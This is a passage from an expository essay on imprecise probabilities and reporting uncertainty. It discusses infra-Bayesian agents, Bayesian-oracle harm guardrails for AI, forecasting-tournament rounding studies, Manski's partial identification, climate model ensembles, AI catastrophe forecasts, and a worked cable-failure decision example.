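In one test, one slot machine's payout probability ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and another's from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It beat Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the possible pairs would also have chosen the second machine, so this test shows no advantage over a sensible single model.

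They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But the agent knew the predictor's accuracy and every payoff, so the test involved planning with known probabilities and no uncertainty over models.

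The most informative test had two machines that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent put no weights on "safe" and "risky", while the Bayesian agents had a fixed prior. Regret is the expected reward lost by not playing the best machine:

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
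|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and far worse than one with the right prior in a mostly safe world. A less extreme prior would probably have removed most of its advantage over the first. The regrets in the table imply that the trap loses an average of 9.6 points per play in a risky world, while avoiding the better machine loses 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that knows which machine is which should therefore avoid the better one once its credence in a risky world passes 4%. A Bayesian that started with a credence of 10% or 50% would have been cautious too.

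### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail, which is a check that blocks an AI system's proposed actions if they look too dangerous. It considers many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability based on the data and its own probability that an action causes harm. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible, because averaging can hide a high probability of harm given by a minority of theories that turn out to be right.

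To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a chosen fraction, the cutoff, of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are five theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 |
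| C | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 0.027. With a cutoff of 0.05, theories A, B and C remain and the bound is 0.05. Lowering the cutoff to 0.03 adds D and raises the bound to 0.30, and lowering it to 0.005 adds E and raises the bound to 0.90. A guardrail that blocks any action with a bound above 0.10 would allow this action only with the 0.05 cutoff.

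Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cutoff is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is then never too low, even if the kind of data changes over time. This requires the true theory to have been on the list from the start. (A simpler bound, for independent data from a fixed source, uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Here it would pick D.)

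For the guarantee to hold with 1,024 equally probable theories and 95% confidence, the cutoff must be below about 1 in 20,000, so a theory leaves the set only after the data have almost ruled it out.

The researchers tested the guardrail on a game with ten slot machines and 1,024 theories of how they paid out. A machine exploded and ended the game if it paid out too much, so the most rewarding machines were also the most dangerous. With a high cutoff, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With a low cutoff, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were small. With cutoffs in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer a worst-case guardrail to an averaging one, at least when the list of theories is complete and the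 prior is right, the conditions in which averaging should do best.

Even an accurate guardrail can allow too much total risk if it judges one action at a time. If each action independently has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### When every action might be harmful

A system that judges actions by their worst case over enough hypotheses will forbid almost everything, because almost any action leads to disaster under some theory. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and note that some simple theories may wrongly classify harmless actions as harmful and still fit an arbitrarily large dataset.

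More data doesn't help if two theories differ only on whether some untried action is catastrophic, because no observation so far can distinguish them, as with the two hypotheses about swans outside Raleigh. Trying the action would show which is right, but the guardrail exists to prevent that. The only way to exclude the theory that predicts catastrophe is to give it a low enough prior or raise the cutoff, and a higher cutoff weakens the guarantee.

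Rules that compare actions, such as Γ-maximin, always choose something, but when the set contains too many models, the choice no longer depends on the evidence. With the vacuous set, which contains every probability distribution, the clinic's largest possible losses are 20 for sending a patient home, 14 for treating flu and 8 for intensive care, so every patient goes to intensive care whatever their symptoms.

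Bengio and colleagues suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence about actions it could not safely try. A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), instead describes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. That probability grows with the number of interpretations. With twenty interpretations, each with an independent 2% chance of being violated, it is about 33%.

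*SAGE* (2026), a design for controlling generative AI, calculates the highest expected harm of each possible response over a set of posteriors. The possible responses include a normal answer, a limited safe answer, internal review and a refusal, so a high value for the normal answer doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a method that measures how much releasing a prediction would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a threshold, so harm that would happen anyway doesn't count against the prediction. The method assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and the paper says that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Withholding a warning about sepsis would be one of those cases.

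## Reporting bounds, one number, or both

A hospital's classifier can compute with a credal set and still show the doctor one probability. People can also report their beliefs in a different form from the one in which they hold them. *Should you go with your best guess?* treats the choice of what to report as a question about communication. Someone whose credence is 40% may say "35% to 45%" because they have little confidence in the figure, but their credence is still 40%.

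People can also give a range because they don't have time to work out an exact answer. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, imagines people who have five seconds to say how likely 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are to produce exactly 425 heads. They may manage only "less than 1%", although the probability is about 1 in 3 million.

Conversely, someone with a credal set may report a single number because a form has room for only one, or because a tournament scores only single numbers. A theory of belief therefore doesn't settle what to report, which depends on what readers will do with the answer and how they are likely to misread it.

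### One number and how far it might move

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the exiles they were backing had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. But they wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as a warning about vague language.

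Gregory Lewis, whose defence of precise forecasts DiGiovanni answers, thinks that rounding a number also loses information. Suppose someone guesses that the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year is 12%. Anyone who values famine prevention by multiplying by 10% instead will get a value one-sixth lower than the original guess implies, even though the rounded number sounds more modest. Adding "roughly" doesn't help much, because it doesn't show which digit is in doubt.

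Lewis would keep the 12% and state its resilience beside it. The forecaster might add that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by six points, or that the median of a panel of top forecasters could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. Readers can calculate with the 12% and use the resilience to judge whether more research is worth doing.

A coherent credence equals the average of the credences the person might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So someone who says "37%, but an hour's thought could double or halve it" must think halving is twice as likely as doubling, since two-thirds of 18.5% plus one-third of 74% is 37%.

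One reader of the proposal replied that ranges are easier for the public to follow, and that sometimes several numbers feel equally justified or none does. Lewis's format doesn't suit someone who feels that way about the numbers, because they can say what lies outside their range but would have to invent the 12%.

### What rounding costs

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from 1,832 people in one team, the Good Judgment Project. They compared the Brier penalty of the original forecasts with the penalty after moving each forecast to the midpoint of a broad category.

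The categories correspond to the ways in which intelligence analysts express doubt. Phrases like "we assess" divide probabilities into two categories, and "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide them into three. Official lists of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely" use seven. The table gives the median increase in the penalty across questions:

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories (2015) |
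|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The best forecasters lost the most because their forecasts contained the most information. Their average losses were even larger, at 562% for two categories and 6.1% for the official seven. This is partly due to arithmetic. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a penalty of 0.0004, and moving it to 25% raises the penalty to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much.

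But rounding made superforecasters less accurate all along the probability scale, including between 43% and 56%, where the average loss was 1.8%. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, probably because some of those forecasts were overconfident.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories that didn't detectably reduce each person's accuracy. For superforecasters, that number averaged 11.3, which makes each category about nine percentage points wide. Lewis warns against treating this as a limit on useful precision, because a forecaster who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still pick the better of the two slightly more than half the time, and a study can miss a benefit that small. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability tended to be more precise, but education and numeracy made almost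 no difference once the analysis accounted for forecasting skill.

The study is good evidence against vague phrases and fixed categories. It is weaker evidence against ranges that forecasters choose for themselves, because it compares single numbers with coarser single numbers. "High confidence" covers everything from 67% to 100%, whatever the analyst thinks, while a forecaster who reports 70% to 76% loses very little precision.

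DiGiovanni makes a related point about Lewis's claim that precise forecasts do better than chance. Chance here means picking numbers at random, and a person who reports a range hasn't picked a number. DiGiovanni also doubts that success in forecasting geopolitics settles how precise people should be in other areas, because any view on how well the skill transfers is uncertain. On average, the tournament's forecasts came only 76 days before the question closed.

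Decisions also tend to depend on several uncertain quantities at once, and moderate doubt about each can produce a wide range for the answer. If a plan succeeds only when five independent conditions hold, and each has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its chance of success lies between about 1% and 8%, an almost eightfold difference.

These replies defend imprecise beliefs on unfamiliar questions, but they don't show that a report should leave out a best guess. Lewis's main worry about reporting no longer applies if the forecaster gives both a range and a number.

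### Starting from what the data imply

A survey asks 1,000 people whether they have a job. Only 800 answer, and 60% of those say yes. If none of the other 200 has a job, the share employed is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. The gap between these bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a survey of a million people with the same response rate would have the same gap.

The economist Charles Manski has built a method on this observation, called partial identification. The analyst first reports what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions one at a time:

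| Assumption added at each step | Share employed |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| People who didn't answer are no more likely to have a job than those who did | 48% to 60% |
| The two groups differ by at most 10 percentage points | 58% to 60% |
| The two groups are the same | 60% |

Many researchers go straight to the last row, which assumes that data are what statisticians call "missing at random". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski states a "law of decreasing credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Readers of the table can stop at the last row whose assumptions they accept.

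Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. In one common form, two teams publish contradictory figures, say 52% and 66% employed, because they made different assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Both figures fall within the range in the first row of the table. Manski blames incentives, since the public wants simple answers and the scientific community rewards strong findings. Some researchers change the question to get an exact answer. For example, they estimate a treatment's effect only on the people whose treatment an administrative rule changed, although the policy would apply to everyone.

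Larger samples reduce statistical imprecision, but they don't make up for weak data or poor knowledge of the setting. Manski (2026), accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge Award, said that researchers measure and report statistical imprecision, although weak data and poor knowledge of the setting are often the deeper difficulty.

Medicine has the same difficulty, because nobody observes how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't receive. Suppose the records of three clinicians give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1 for the probability of survival under some treatment. If the three groups of patients have the same probability of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The widest range sets the lower end of this answer, and the narrowest has no effect on it. If the three ranges had no value in common, the groups could not all have the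 same probability.

The usual complaint is that such bounds are too wide to use. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. Manski replies that if the credible bounds are wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusions they wanted.

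That is a fair reply when the analyst has nothing to add. It is less convincing when the analyst has informal knowledge, such as a hunch, based on years of survey work, about who refuses to answer. Lewis would have the analyst adjust the number to reflect the hunch. Manski's method uses the hunch only if the analyst can state it as an assumption and defend it. This makes the report easier to check, but the report can leave out something true.

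### A range of climate models

Several dozen groups run climate models. The models share the same basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they approximate them. Nobody has found a reliable way to pick the best one using the historical record. Most studies combine the models' outputs into a single projected path for each emissions scenario, partly because modellers think policymakers need one.

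Modellers also point out that the average of the models has tracked the past climate better than the individual models do on average. Much of this follows from algebra. Suppose one model is 0.4 degrees too warm and another is 0.2 degrees too warm. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The averaged model is 0.3 degrees too warm, so its squared error is 0.09. Whenever the models differ, the averaged model's squared error is lower than the average of their squared errors. This holds here even though both models are too warm and the second is much more accurate than the averaged model.

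In a 2021 paper, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio kept the projections separate and treated each credible model as possibly correct. They calculated what each climate policy would cost under each model, counting both emissions cuts and damage from warming, and then used minimax regret to choose a policy. They gave the models no weights and did not claim that the middle of the range was more likely than the ends.

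The highest and lowest projections in a range like this are inner bounds, though readers can easily mistake them for the limits of what could happen. The models in a study are usually those whose teams chose to take part. A credible model that nobody has built, or whose team didn't take part, could give a projection outside the range.

### The dispute over AI catastrophe

In autumn 2026, people argued publicly about single-number estimates of the risk that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had posted that the risk over the next decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

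Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that trading estimates of P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a good way to start a conversation about AI. Forecasters normally stay honest by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens, which doesn't work well for human extinction. Harford adds that even an accurate number can miss what matters. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles.

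*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why an honestly reported probability can still mislead. Most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. When an expert gives a 20% chance of extinction, listeners assume that this number does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts a client's risk of going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed.

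Valentine suggests explaining that no good models exist before giving the number, though people who quote the number usually leave the explanation out. The other suggestions are to use words such as "small but serious", to quote a survey of researchers, or to decline to give a figure. Each of these leaves something out. The survey's error bars, for instance, show only how well it sampled researchers' opinions, and with enough researchers they would shrink to almost nothing even if no one had learned anything about AI.

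Valentine doesn't suggest a range, and a range alone would have the same problem. Many listeners would interpret "2% to 40%" as the error bars on a calculation. They would need to know which assumptions lead to 2% and which to 40%.

### What a spread of forecasts shows

The dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September pools the forecasts of four leading AI systems and reports their unweighted median. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event, with AI as its immediate cause, that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Earlier in the year, the institute had put a similar question to a panel of human experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives their answers for different speeds of AI progress:

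| Forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the four AI systems (Opus 5) | 1.5% |
| Median of the four | 6% |
| Highest of the four (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.5% |
| Median human expert | 2% |
| Median human expert, if AI progress is slow | 1% |
| Median human expert, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |

(Harford gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as under 5%, perhaps because the forecasts had changed since the launch.)

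The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. Neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least about 4.5%, which means three of the systems roughly agree and one is an outlier. The agreement is weak evidence, because the systems probably learned from much of the same text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each system does its own web research and submits a short rationale with its main sources. Those rationales could show whether the systems reached similar numbers for different reasons or by repeating the same article.

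The range from 1.5% to 7.5% shows how far four forecasters disagree. It doesn't bound what the evidence allows, since each forecast is a single number that its author might have chosen from a wide range. If all four had said 6%, the spread would be zero, but we would understand the question no better. Adding a fifth forecaster could widen the range but not narrow it.

Forecasters may also seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. The 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave catastrophic outcomes within five years at least a 10% probability in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% probability. But the MIT survey's definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion. When the institute asked its panel about an event that kills at least 50 people or causes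 $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave it a 62% probability by 2050.

The panel's answers for slow and rapid progress are more useful than the spread, because they show how the probability depends on the assumed speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. A reader with a view on how fast AI will progress can choose between these figures or weight them.

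Some decisions don't need that much information. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk by 2050 is above 1%, the lowest and highest AI forecasts lead to the same choice.

### A report that a reader can act on

The engineers with the cable can report their results in a way that meets most of these objections. Their two models of the daily load give failure probabilities of 0.00003 a day (the normal distribution) and 0.003 a day (the t distribution).

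Suppose that reinforcing the cable costs $500 a day and would prevent a failure. It is worth paying for when the probability of failure times the loss exceeds $500, so the decision flips at $500 divided by the loss:

| Loss from a failure | Probability at which the decision flips | What the bounds imply |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.005 | Leave the cable alone |
| $1 million | 0.0005 | The models disagree |
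| $20 million | 0.000025 | Reinforce it |

In the first and third rows, the flip point lies outside the bounds, so the bounds are enough to decide. The engineers could report only the bounds, as long as they say which models the bounds cover. In the second row, the reader needs more than the bounds, and a best guess may help.

Lyon tested whether a best guess adds anything to a range. He asked 350 people for a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess on each of 30 questions about events in the coming month. He then combined the answers in three ways. The baseline was a plain average of the best guesses. The second method weighted each best guess by 1 minus the width of the person's range, so narrower ranges counted more. The third used the same weights but replaced each best guess with the midpoint of the range.

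For example, suppose Ann says 0.7, with a range of 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob says 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.8. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.3. The plain average of their best guesses is 0.50, the weighted average of their best guesses is 0.59, and the weighted average of their midpoints is 0.63.

In the experiment, weighting the best guesses lowered the Brier penalty by 7.6% on average, and weighting the midpoints lowered it by 4.8%. So the widths added information to the best guesses, which themselves contained information that the midpoints lacked. These are modest gains from one experiment on short-term questions, but asking for both bounds and a best guess takes little extra effort.

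For a failure that would cost $1 million, the engineers' report might read:

> The probability that the cable fails on a given day is between 0.00003 and 0.003. The lower figure assumes that daily loads follow a normal distribution. The upper figure assumes a distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. The record of loads is too short to choose between them, and other shapes could give figures outside this range. Reinforcing the cable pays for itself if the probability is above 0.0005. The engineers' best guess is 0.00034, based on their judgement that the heavy-tailed distribution should have a weight of 10%. If that weight were above about 15%, they would recommend reinforcement.

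Without the best guess, a reader might take the middle of the range, 0.0015, and reinforce the cable against the engineers' advice. Stating the 15% shows how small a change in the weight would reverse that advice. If the engineers have no grounds for the 10%, they can leave out the best guess and still state the 15%, so that readers can judge whether the heavy tail is at least that plausible.

The engineers can also say what would change their minds, as Lewis recommends. If they observed a single load four standard deviations above the mean, they would raise the weight on the heavy-tailed distribution to about 65% and the probability of failure to about 0.002 a day, and they would recommend reinforcing the cable.
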